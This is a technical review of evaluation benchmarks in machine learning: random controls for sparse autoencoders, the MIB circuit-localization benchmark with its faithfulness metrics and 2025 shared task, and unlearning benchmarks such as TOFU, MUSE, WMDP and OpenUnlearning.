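An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on RAVEL, because half the score is for leaving other facts alone. The trained SAE's lead over the frozen decoder is 75 per cent of its own score above 0.5, but the soft-frozen decoder scores slightly higher than the trained SAE. At layer 19 the trained SAE scores only 0.512, barely above 0.5, so it means little that most of the controls score about 0.49 there.

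### A partly trained control is not fully random

These shares depend on what each control can still learn. An SAE with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder still trains about 170 million encoder weights. The encoder determines when latents activate, and the interpretability and probing scores depend on this, so these two controls still train the part that the metrics test. The frozen encoder is a stricter control for both metrics. Against it, the trained SAE's share on one-latent probing rises from 13 to 38 per cent, and the interpretability gap is large.

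The soft-frozen decoder can also partly align with real features. Its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets each latent turn up to 37 degrees from its starting direction, so a latent that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, about thirty times what two random directions typically have. The study concludes that the control can't align with real features, because a given feature has less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within the allowed distance of any starting direction, but that calculation rules out only close alignment. When the study raised the limit to 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity to about 0.3, the RAVEL score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. A latent apparently doesn't have to point closely at a feature to be useful for editing it, so a good RAVEL score doesn't prove that the latents are the model's own features.

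### SAEs trained on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained the whole SAE and randomised the language model instead. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the normal trained model;
- the model with all its weights redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
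- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output) left in place;
- the model as it was before training;
- a noise control, the trained model with a new random vector for each token every time it appears.

For each SAE, a language model explained 100 latents and used the explanations to judge whether marked tokens activated the latent. AUROCs for the trained and randomised models were similar, and both were far above the noise control, which stayed near chance. Heap and colleagues plot the overall results as curves but report individual scores for some randomly chosen latents from the largest model. Two from the trained model's first layer scored 0.961 and 0.970, and two from layer 28 scored 0.713 and 0.625. Five from the noise control scored between 0.46 and 0.57.

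Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and randomised models. Loss recovered is uninformative for randomised models, because they predict text badly whether or not SAE reconstructions replace their activations.

The latents differed between the trained and randomised models. One latent from a randomised model activated on "Stark" in the city name Starkville, in a company called Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark, responding to the token regardless of its meaning. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is low when a latent responds to only one or two. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model but stayed low in the randomised models. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

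A random layer can preserve such token features. Suppose an input x equals Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can still find them. Real transformers also have non-linear layers, but small random networks with a non-linear layer gave sparse outputs too.

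### Whether the metric or the method failed

Both teams revised their conclusions. Heap and colleagues originally called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and its current version says the result does not mean that SAEs fail to learn meaningful features. The February 2026 abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's mechanisms, but the later abstract says only that the metrics are not enough to show that they do.

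The later conclusions fit the evidence better. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of Heap and colleagues' first version, one reply noted that single-token latents are the easiest to explain, so a metric that rewards easy explanations will favour them. It also quoted a 2023 Anthropic study that had already trained an SAE on a random one-layer model. The researchers found many single-token latents and could not make much sense of the others. People reading the latents could see a difference that the average score missed.

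Other measurements can separate trained models from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high explanation scores on a random GPT-2, but the latents did not reappear when the SAE was retrained from a different random start. A random control also doesn't always score close to the trained model. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for concepts in individual numbers in an activation, reports 0.801 on a trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 on a random one, with a floor of 0.5. Training therefore accounts for 64 per cent of the trained model's score above the floor.

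*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan that appeared to show activity in a dead fish, turns the comparison into a significance test. A researcher applies the same method to B randomised models and computes

p = (1 + number of randomised models that score at least as high) / (1 + B)

With three randomised models, p can't be lower than 0.25, however large the gap. She needs at least 19 to reach 0.05.

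### Controls in current suites

Few suites include a random or untrained control by default. MIB includes Mueller and colleagues' random circuits, and SteerScope, a steering benchmark, includes a control with shuffled labels. AxBench does not test a random direction, but its bag-of-words classifier, which does not use the model, can serve as a control for concept detection. Measured against this classifier, DiffMean's own share is about 6 per cent. SAEBench compares SAEs with principal components and individual channels, but its paper covers untrained networks only in an appendix. In his audit of the suite, Chanin compared SAEs at different stages of training.

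Some researchers add their own random controls. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which applies an SAE to a model of patients' disease histories, includes random directions among its comparisons, though an average of 14.0 features are active in this control, compared with 18.3 in the SAE. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* criticises standard tests of whether SAEs recover concepts because they have no explicit control, and compares each latent with matched random ones.

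*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training all three of its controls alongside any new SAE, with the same data and settings, and comparing the SAE with them on each metric separately. Each SAE takes about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU, so the controls add about 36 hours to each comparison. A suite could supply the code for the controls but not reusable scores, because a new design needs controls trained under its own conditions.

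## Circuit-localization benchmarks and their shared competition

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests whether a method can locate a computation within a language model. Mueller and colleagues released it in April 2025 with two tracks. In the circuit track, a method must identify the connections between components that a model relies on for a task. In the causal variable track, it must find the part of an activation that represents a particular quantity, such as the carried 1 in an addition.

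Both tracks use four tasks. The model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John (indirect object identification, or IOI), adds and subtracts numbers of up to two digits, answers multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answers school science questions from the ARC dataset, which has an easy part and a harder one. The causal variable track also uses RAVEL's questions about cities. Four of the five models are ordinary (GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B). Mueller and colleagues trained the fifth to contain a known circuit.

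Looking for the circuit behind a task makes little sense if the model can't do the task. GPT-2 Small completes 92 per cent of the IOI sentences correctly but answers only 6 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so the circuit track uses it only for IOI. Twelve pairs of model and task remain. The amount of data varies widely between them, with 1,000 sentences in each IOI test set but only 50 questions in each multiple-choice test set.

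### Finding and testing a circuit

Every input in MIB comes with fixed altered versions, called counterfactual inputs. In the sentence about Mary and John, John gives the apple. Suppose that Mary gives it in the altered version, so that the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". A typical method then works as follows:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save the activations.
2. For each connection, estimate how far the model's preference for "Mary" would fall if that connection carried its value from the altered sentence.
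3. Rank the connections by this estimate and keep the top ones, say 1 per cent.

To test the circuit, an evaluator replaces the value of every connection outside it with the value from the altered sentence. The choice of altered sentence partly defines the task. If the altered sentence had a random name in place of Mary, the test would be whether the model assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to that name, and a different circuit might perform best.

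The preference m is a difference in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. Faithfulness compares the circuit C with the full model N and with the empty circuit ∅, in which every connection carries its altered value:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model favours "Mary" over "John" by 3, the empty circuit favours "John" by 3, and the circuit being tested favours "Mary" by 1.5. Its faithfulness is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1.

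### Two summaries of one curve

Bigger circuits are usually more faithful, so a single score would depend on where a researcher set the cut-off. MIB therefore measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them, and summarises the curve in two ways. If C_k is the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

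CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk  and  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Higher CPR and lower CMD are better. In practice, the evaluator uses the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies the gap between neighbouring sizes by the average of the values at those sizes.

Here are two invented methods, measured at only three sizes:

| Method | f at 10% | f at 50% | f at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
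| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.03 | 0.33 |

A's CPR is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.86 and B's is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 1.025, so B scores better on CPR. A's CMD is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.04 and B's is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.325, so B scores much worse on CMD.

B's middle circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when a circuit leaves out components that make the right answer less likely. CPR rewards this overshoot and CMD penalises it. Mueller and colleagues defend having both metrics because earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for two different aims. CPR is suited to finding the components that help the model answer correctly, and CMD to explaining everything the model does on the task, including what makes it less likely to answer correctly.

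### The built-in methods and their scores

MIB's circuit baselines differ mainly in how they score a connection.

- **Activation patching** replaces one connection's value at a time and measures the change in m. It is exact, but it needs a separate run for every connection, so Mueller and colleagues could afford it only on the smaller models.
- **Attribution patching** estimates the same change for all connections together as (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a, where a is the original value, a′ is the altered one and the gradient ∂m/∂a says how sensitive m is to a.
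- **Attribution patching with integrated gradients** averages the gradient over several steps between the original and altered values, since one gradient can be a poor guide to a large change. The "inputs" variant moves the model's input in five steps. The "activations" variant does this layer by layer and takes longer.
- **Information flow routes** keep a connection if the sending component's output closely resembles the receiving component's input. They use no altered sentence.
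- **Learned masks** train a weight for every connection, so that the model behaves as before with as few connections as possible. MIB uses a version called uniform gradient sampling.
- **Random circuits** are the control.

The table gives some of the CMD scores, where lower is better. The last column is the AUROC on the model with a known circuit, where higher is better. A dash means the method needed too much compute to run.

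| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Llama | Easy science, Llama | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
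| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.74 |
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

The random score of about 0.75 is what we would expect if a circuit recovers nothing with up to half of the connections. Its distance from 1 then stays at 1 up to k = 0.5 and falls in a straight line to 0 at k = 1, which gives an area of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and a matching CPR of 0.25.

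Information flow routes did worse than the control on two of the pairs, scoring 0.84 against 0.74 for Llama on IOI and 0.76 against 0.74 for Llama on the harder science questions. A circuit that was merely useless would score below 0.84, so at some sizes these circuits must have pushed the model further towards the wrong answer than the altered sentence did, or overshot to more than twice the full model's preference. On most other pairs the method beat the control, sometimes by a wide margin.

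Mueller and colleagues concluded that integrated gradients on inputs performed best on average. Its lead on CMD is thin, with an average of 0.07 over the published results against 0.08 for plain attribution patching. The two methods have the same average if Qwen on IOI is excluded. Its lead on CPR is much clearer. In the tables of *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the organisers' report on the competition, it beat plain attribution patching everywhere, for example by 3.20 to 1.29 for Gemma on IOI.

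Those tables also show that a method's CPR and CMD aren't always computed from the same circuits. For any one set of circuits, the two must add up to at least 1, because f + |1 − f| is never below 1. But attribution patching for Llama on the IOI task has a CPR of 0.85 and a CMD of 0.01, which add up to only 0.86. Presumably the CPR circuits keep the connections with the most positive scores, while the CMD circuits keep those with the largest scores of either sign.

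Methods that select whole components did poorly partly because, in MIB, including an attention head adds as much to a circuit's measured size as including all its outgoing connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains why this rule might still be useful. Keeping every outgoing connection lets a component act through routes that the method never identified, which can make the circuit look better than it is.

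Activation patching measures each connection's effect exactly, yet for Qwen on IOI it scored worse than its own faster approximation, 0.49 against 0.16. Mueller and colleagues had run it on fewer examples, which may explain some of the gap. They also point to a deeper problem, which is that the effects of changing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, give an example from GPT-2. A group of attention heads called name movers normally supplies the answer "Mary", and a set of backup heads takes over if the name movers fail. When the team patched each group alone, the backups had an effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, because the backups compensated for the patched name movers. When the team also held later components at their normal values, which prevented them from compensating,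 the name movers had the larger effect, 1.16 against 0.60.

### The model with a known circuit

Because nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary model, the best CPR or CMD a method could reach is also unknown. Mueller and colleagues therefore followed an earlier project, InterpBench, and trained a model to perform IOI through connections they had chosen. On this model, the AUROC measures how well a method's scores separate the true connections from the rest.

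Activation patching had an AUROC of 0.28 and attribution patching on whole components had 0.30, both below the random circuits' average of 0.44. Activation patching tended to rank the true connections below the others, so its ranking is still informative, and reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.72. The random circuits' average came from only three draws and was expected to be 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths in this column mean little.

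Methods also rank differently on the known circuit than they do by CMD. Activation patching has the best CMD for GPT-2 on IOI but the worst AUROC on the known circuit. One version of attribution patching replaces activations with their averages instead of values from the altered sentence. It had the second-best AUROC, 0.78, but its CMD for GPT-2 on IOI was 0.28, about ten times that of the standard version. AUROC is measured against a known right answer, but it comes from one artificial model on one task, and a circuit that researchers trained into a model may be easier or harder to find than one that formed by itself. The disagreement is a reason to distrust small differences on either measure.

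### Looking for a variable inside an activation

The causal variable track starts from a hypothesis about how the model does a task. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model works out whether to carry a 1. To test a method, an evaluator runs the model on "17 + 25 =", which needs a carry, and on "30 + 47 =", which doesn't. The evaluator copies the values of the features that supposedly hold the carry from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25. If those features do hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

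MIB compares five ways of choosing what to copy:

- the full vector, meaning the whole activation at that point;
- some of its plain dimensions, the individual numbers in the activation;
- some of its principal components;
- some latents of a public SAE;
- directions learned by distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains them so that the swaps have the predicted effect.

A learned mask selects which dimensions, components or latents to use, and it trains on the same hypothesis as DAS. Each cell below gives the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

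| Method | Position of the right option (easy science, Gemma) | Right option's letter (multiple choice, Llama) | Carry (addition, Llama) | City's continent (RAVEL, Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 90 (99) | 52 (66) | 75 (84) |
| Plain dimensions | 63 (80) | 85 (98) | 52 (64) | 63 (65) |
| Principal components | 64 (81) | 49 (60) | 47 (61) | 63 (65) |
| SAE latents | 54 (70) | 74 (99) | 41 (60) | 64 (70) |
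| Full vector | 43 (74) | 74 (100) | 35 (46) | 48 (64) |

DAS generally did best. Mueller and colleagues did not find this surprising, because DAS is the only method that learns its features from the hypothesis. SAE latents scored lower than plain dimensions in 14 of the 16 averages that allow the comparison, the same in one, and a single point higher in one.

This result is harder to explain away than AxBench's, where a wrong label could make the SAE baseline choose the wrong latent. Here, the mask selects latents using training data, not their labels. However, the public SAEs were not trained for these tasks, and they lose some information when they reconstruct an activation, while plain dimensions lose none. Mueller and colleagues also did not search exhaustively for good settings for any baseline, so a better mask might narrow the gap.

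The full-vector results show why the average over layers matters. In the best layer, copying the whole activation transfers the correct option's letter in every case, because a copy made late in the model includes the answer. This method does much worse when the task is to change one variable and leave another unchanged.

No method did well on the carry variable. All the baselines were at chance on Gemma, and there were only faint signs of success on Llama. A poor score could mean that the methods missed the variable or that the model adds numbers some other way and has no carry variable, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

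### The 2025 competition

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, based its 2025 shared task on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two in the causal variable track.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined existing methods. Its parallel ensemble averages the scores that three versions of attribution patching give to each connection. Its sequential ensemble uses the scores from integrated gradients as the starting point for a slower method that learns a mask. The hybrid averages all four sets of scores.

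Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues kept the usual scores but changed how connections are selected. They noticed that a connection can help on some examples and hurt on others, so they recomputed the scores on resampled training data and dropped connections whose scores had an unstable sign. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the most helpful connections, and used an optimisation procedure to choose the whole circuit at once instead of adding connections greedily. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) scored complete paths from the model's input to its output.

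| Method | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen | CPR: multiple choice, Qwen | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, inputs (baseline) | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Stable connections | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Whole paths | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.57 | – |

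The hybrid ensemble had the highest CPR on all three pairs for which the team submitted it, tying with the parallel ensemble on one. Its biggest gain was on GPT-2, where CPR rose from 1.85 to 2.43. The baseline's circuits already favoured the right name nearly twice as strongly as the full model on average, so this gain means that the ensemble's circuits overshot the full model by even more. Activation patching, one of the original baselines, scored 2.30 on the same pair. Scoring whole paths worked well on GPT-2 but poorly on Qwen.

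*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that Nikankin's team achieved especially strong CMD scores, but the results table only partly supports this. Compared with integrated gradients on inputs, the team's method had a better CMD on three model-task pairs, an equal one on three and a worse one on three. One of the worse results was for Llama on multiple choice, where the team's method scored 0.45 and integrated gradients scored 0.14. The method improved CPR more consistently, scoring higher on seven of the nine pairs.

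Many of the CMD differences are also smaller than the changes in the baseline's own score between reports. For Qwen on multiple choice, the hybrid ensemble led the best baseline by 0.01, while the score for integrated gradients on inputs went from 0.14 in the April 2025 version of MIB to 0.08 in the competition report. With 50 questions, different test questions or a new run could account for that change.

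In the causal variable track, Lea Hirlimann's team extended DAS with non-linear functions. One version passes the features through tanh, a squashing function, and the other adds a small neural network during training. On Llama, the tanh version raised the RAVEL scores from 75 to 84 for continents, from 58 to 70 for countries and from 63 to 72 for languages, and the network version did about as well. The gains on multiple choice were at most 4 points, and on the carry the tanh version scored 53 against 54 for ordinary DAS. Ordinary DAS's score for continents had itself risen from 69 to 75 since the April version.

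The organisers warn that a flexible enough function can find almost any variable, including one the model does not contain. The function may compute the continent itself instead of locating it in the model. MIB's score can't rule this out, because it only checks that the swap has the predicted effect. A control, such as training the same function on a model with random weights, could rule it out, and the report calls for more such controls.

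### New methods and new doubts in 2026

There appears to have been no second competition in 2026, but researchers kept using the benchmark. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that its attribution method, RelP, had the best CMD on three of Llama's five tasks and the second best on the other two. The rival scores are frozen baselines taken from the original MIB paper. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) used MIB's prompts for two of its three tasks and found scores comparable to those of attribution patching. Tan et al. (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, trained a neural network on circuits from some models and tasks to predict circuits in others, and call their results preliminary. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) added half a dozen rival methods to the circuit track and tuned the baselines itself, neither of which the benchmark requires.

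Vaidyanathan and colleagues then ran the circuits from *Matryoshka attribution* through MIB's evaluator, alongside those from their own method, JuntaLearner. Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, but JuntaLearner did far better on CMD. Summed over the twelve pairs, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka attribution. Matryoshka attribution's average CMD was therefore about 0.92, which is worse than a random circuit's. Reporting only one of the two metrics would be very misleading.

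They also object to how both metrics weigh circuit size. Circuits are meant to be small, but the integrals give sizes from 1 to 2 per cent of the components the same weight as sizes from 50 to 51 per cent. Sizes up to 2 per cent make up less than 2 per cent of the range. A method that recovered nothing with 2 per cent of the connections but everything with 5 per cent would still have a CMD of about 0.03, level with the best baselines for GPT-2 on IOI.

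Their alternative, the circuit recognition score, averages faithfulness over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale and gives no credit for faithfulness above 1. In one of their examples, one curve rises early, while another stays at zero until the circuit includes about 1 per cent of the components and then rises above 1. CPR scores the late curve higher, at 1.01 to 0.94. CMD, on which lower is better, also ranks the late curve first, at 0.05 to 0.06. The new score ranks the early curve first, at 0.76 to 0.59.

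Vaidyanathan and colleagues add two measures to capture what faithfulness misses. "Kill" is the share of the model's performance that is lost when an evaluator replaces the circuit's values and leaves the rest of the model alone. "Net" is kill minus the average damage this does to other tasks. A circuit can be faithful and still have low kill if backups elsewhere in the model keep the behaviour going. In their tests on 15 pairs of model and task, Matryoshka attribution had higher faithfulness than the default version of their own method, JuntaLearner, on eight pairs, while JuntaLearner had higher kill on twelve and higher net on thirteen. Each method did best on the measure closest to its own training. Matryoshka attribution trains by replacing everything outside the circuit, which is how evaluators measure faithfulness, while JuntaLearner trains by replacing the circuit itself, which is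 how they measure kill.

The most useful comparison in their results may be between JuntaLearner and exact activation patching of attention heads. With heads ranked by signed effect, activation patching averaged 0.64 for kill, 0.59 for faithfulness and 0.47 for net, against 0.65, 0.59 and 0.48 for JuntaLearner's default version. With heads ranked by absolute effect, activation patching averaged 0.56, 0.50 and 0.40. If the team had included only the absolute ranking, JuntaLearner would have seemed clearly better. Its advantage over the signed ranking is speed on large models. On Llama's slowest task, JuntaLearner took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching.

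Other critics propose different tests for circuits. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compares a circuit's choice with the model's own choice instead of the right answer, and counts agreement separately on the prompts that the model gets wrong. A circuit can match the full model's average logit difference and still make different mistakes. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) measures how much a method's circuits overlap with each other. Its own method, CEAP, was not consistently more faithful than integrated gradients, but its circuits overlapped at least as much and usually more. MIB does not score this overlap, although a researcher who gets a different circuit from each sample of sentences has reason to doubt all of them.

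*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that benchmarks like MIB test whether a method finds the right components, but not whether anyone can explain what those components do. It uses InterpBench's models, whose circuits are known, to build a test in which AI agents have to explain the components.

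## Unlearning benchmarks that bundle baseline methods and relearning attacks

Unlearning has a right answer to compare results with, at least in principle, which circuit benchmarks usually lack. If an author asks a developer to remove her books from a language model, the ideal result is the model the developer would have gotten by training on everything except those books.

Researchers call the data to be removed the forget set and the remaining data the retain set. A model trained only on the retain set is called the retrained model. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) states that an unlearned model should ideally match the retrained model on any metric and any data. Retraining a large model for every removal request would take too much compute, so unlearning methods adjust the existing weights instead. Benchmark developers can still produce a retrained model with little compute if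 they teach the unwanted material by fine-tuning. They fine-tune one copy of a base model on both sets, which gives them the model to unlearn from, and another copy on the retain set alone, which gives them the retrained model.

The retrained model can still get partial credit on questions about the forget set, because some answers are guessable. MUSE scores answers about news articles by their word overlap with the correct answers. The retrained model scores 33.1 out of 100, compared with 63.9 for the model trained on the articles. Ideally, an unlearned model would match the retrained model's score, so one that scores 0 has forgotten too much.

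### How the bundled methods work

Ordinary training minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Most unlearning methods use a different objective on the forget set and add a second term to preserve performance on the retain set. The table simplifies the formulas in *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a framework that includes every method listed.

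| Method | Minimised on the forget set | Minimised on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | log p | Nothing |
| Gradient difference (GradDiff) | log p | −log p |
| "I don't know" training (IdkNLL) | −log of the probability of "I don't know" | −log p |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) | −log p |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | ‖a − cu‖² | ‖a − a₀‖² |

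Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Its objective has no lower limit, because log p keeps falling as p approaches zero, so the method can keep damaging the model long after the model stops giving the answer. GradDiff has the same problem on the forget set, though its second term works against the damage.

NPO compares p with p₀, the original model's probability for the same answer. Its objective can't fall below zero, and it pushes p down less strongly as p shrinks. With β = 0.1, the setting in MUSE, the push is still 67 per cent of its initial strength when the answer has become a thousand times less likely, and 18 per cent at ten billion times less likely. The probability of a long text can easily fall that far, so NPO only weakly limits the decline. A variant called SimNPO replaces p₀ with a constant and adjusts for the length of the answer.

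At a chosen layer, RMU pushes the model's activations on forget-set text towards a random vector multiplied by a constant, while keeping its activations on other text close to their original values. The later layers then receive something like noise when the model reads about the unwanted subject.

### Three benchmarks from 2024

TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the three benchmarks in Dorna and colleagues' framework, differ mainly in how the model learned what it has to forget. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses invented authors, and MUSE uses news articles and the Harry Potter books. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses hazardous knowledge that models had already learned in pretraining.

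| | TOFU | MUSE | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the knowledge | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Pretraining |
| Bundled methods | Gradient ascent, GradDiff, "I don't know" training and a variant of GradDiff | Gradient ascent and NPO, each with and without two kinds of retain-set protection, and two others | LLMU, SCRUB, SSD and the team's own method |
| Main measure of forgetting | A statistical test | Memorisation and privacy leakage | Multiple-choice accuracy |
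| Reference | Retrained model | Retrained model | Chance (25 per cent) |

For TOFU, GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on them, then tested methods for making the models forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. Their main measure, "forget quality", is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of a model retrained without the forgotten authors. The truth ratio is the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct one, adjusted for length. A high forget quality means that the test found no clear difference between the two models' truth ratios.

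None of the four bundled methods reached a forget quality of 0.05 when there were two authors to forget. With more authors, some reached high forget quality but left the model unusable. Five months later, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99, out of a maximum of 1, on the two-author task. But forget quality is a p-value, and two authors provide only 40 questions. A test on so few can miss real differences, so a high p-value is weak evidence that the models are the same.

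MUSE adds a test for privacy. A membership inference attack guesses whether a text was in the training data, usually from how probable the model finds it. Lee and colleagues measure the attack's AUROC at separating forget-set texts from unseen ones and compute

privacy leakage = (AUROC of unlearned model − AUROC of retrained model) / AUROC of retrained model

The ideal is zero. A large negative value means that the forgotten text still looks familiar to the model, and a large positive one means that it looks suspiciously unfamiliar. These are some of the scores on news, with leakage as a percentage:

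| Model | Verbatim recall | Forget-set questions | Privacy leakage | Retain-set questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |

GradDiff looks close to the retrained model on forget-set questions, but its leakage implies an AUROC of about 0.98, so an attacker could identify almost every forgotten article. Only gradient ascent came close to the ideal on privacy, and it scored 0 on the articles it was supposed to retain. Retain-set scores also fell as the forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and again with each successive removal request. Lee and colleagues used a single learning rate for the gradient methods and fixed β, so better tuning might have improved the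 results.

WMDP uses multiple-choice questions about biology, computer security and chemistry as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, leaving out the most sensitive details. Li and colleagues describe 4,157 questions and an unlearning method called CUT, while later work uses 3,668 questions and a method called RMU. CUT pushes a model's activations in a direction computed from prompts such as "You are a novice at" followed by a subject, while RMU uses a random direction. On the model Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered accuracy from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent on biology and from 42.9 to 24.9 per cent on computer security. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent. SCRUB, the best bundled baseline on biology, left biology accuracy at 45.2 per cent and lowered MMLU accuracy to 53.7 per cent.

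WMDP tests the removal of knowledge learned in pretraining, the case that matters most for safety, but it has no comparison model retrained without the hazardous material. The target is therefore a score near chance, as in SAEBench's unlearning metric, and nobody knows how a model that had never read the material would score. Li and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge. Linear probes on the unlearned models did only slightly better than chance, and an automated search for prompts to extract the answers failed after 2,500 steps, although it had succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50. The search covered only two questions, and they did not report a fine-tuning attack in these tests. They expected a company that serves a closed model to apply unlearning after any fine-tuning by customers. That would weaken a relearning attack on a closed model, but it doesn't help once the weights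 are public.

### OpenUnlearning and its test of the metrics

By 2025 each benchmark had its own code, and researchers had often tested a method on only one of them. Dorna and colleagues combined the three benchmarks, nine methods, and 16 metrics in one framework and publicly released more than 450 trained models. The maintainers of TOFU and MUSE now direct users to it. Researchers can write a new method once and run it on every benchmark. They can also use metrics designed for one benchmark on others, such as MUSE's privacy attacks on TOFU. The framework also includes stress tests that use relearning, probing, and quantization (storing the weights with less precision).

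The most original part is a test of the metrics. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on the facts to be forgotten in TOFU and 30 on similar text without those facts. They varied the format of the text, using biographies instead of questions and answers for some models. A metric's faithfulness is its AUROC for distinguishing the two groups.

They then fine-tuned about 400 unlearned models on the forget set for one epoch, leaving out models that had lost more than 20 per cent of their utility or had not forgotten enough by the metric in question. A retrained model also learns from this data, so they compared the gains:

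R = gain of the retrained model / gain of the unlearned model, capped at 1

If a metric rises by 0.2 for the retrained model and 0.4 for the unlearned one, R is 0.5. The unlearned model has learned the facts faster than the retrained model, which never knew them, so it probably still held some knowledge that the metric didn't detect. The quantization test penalises a metric that rises when the weights lose precision, because rounding can't add knowledge.

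| Metric | Faithfulness | Relearning | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Min-K membership attack | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Extraction strength did best overall. It measures how little of an answer the model needs to see to complete the rest. The truth ratio, which TOFU relies on, was the most faithful metric but one of the worst at predicting relearning. The membership attack behind MUSE's privacy score was also faithful but unreliable after quantization. *EvoMU* (2026) adds that this attack's results can vary greatly between random samples of the data.

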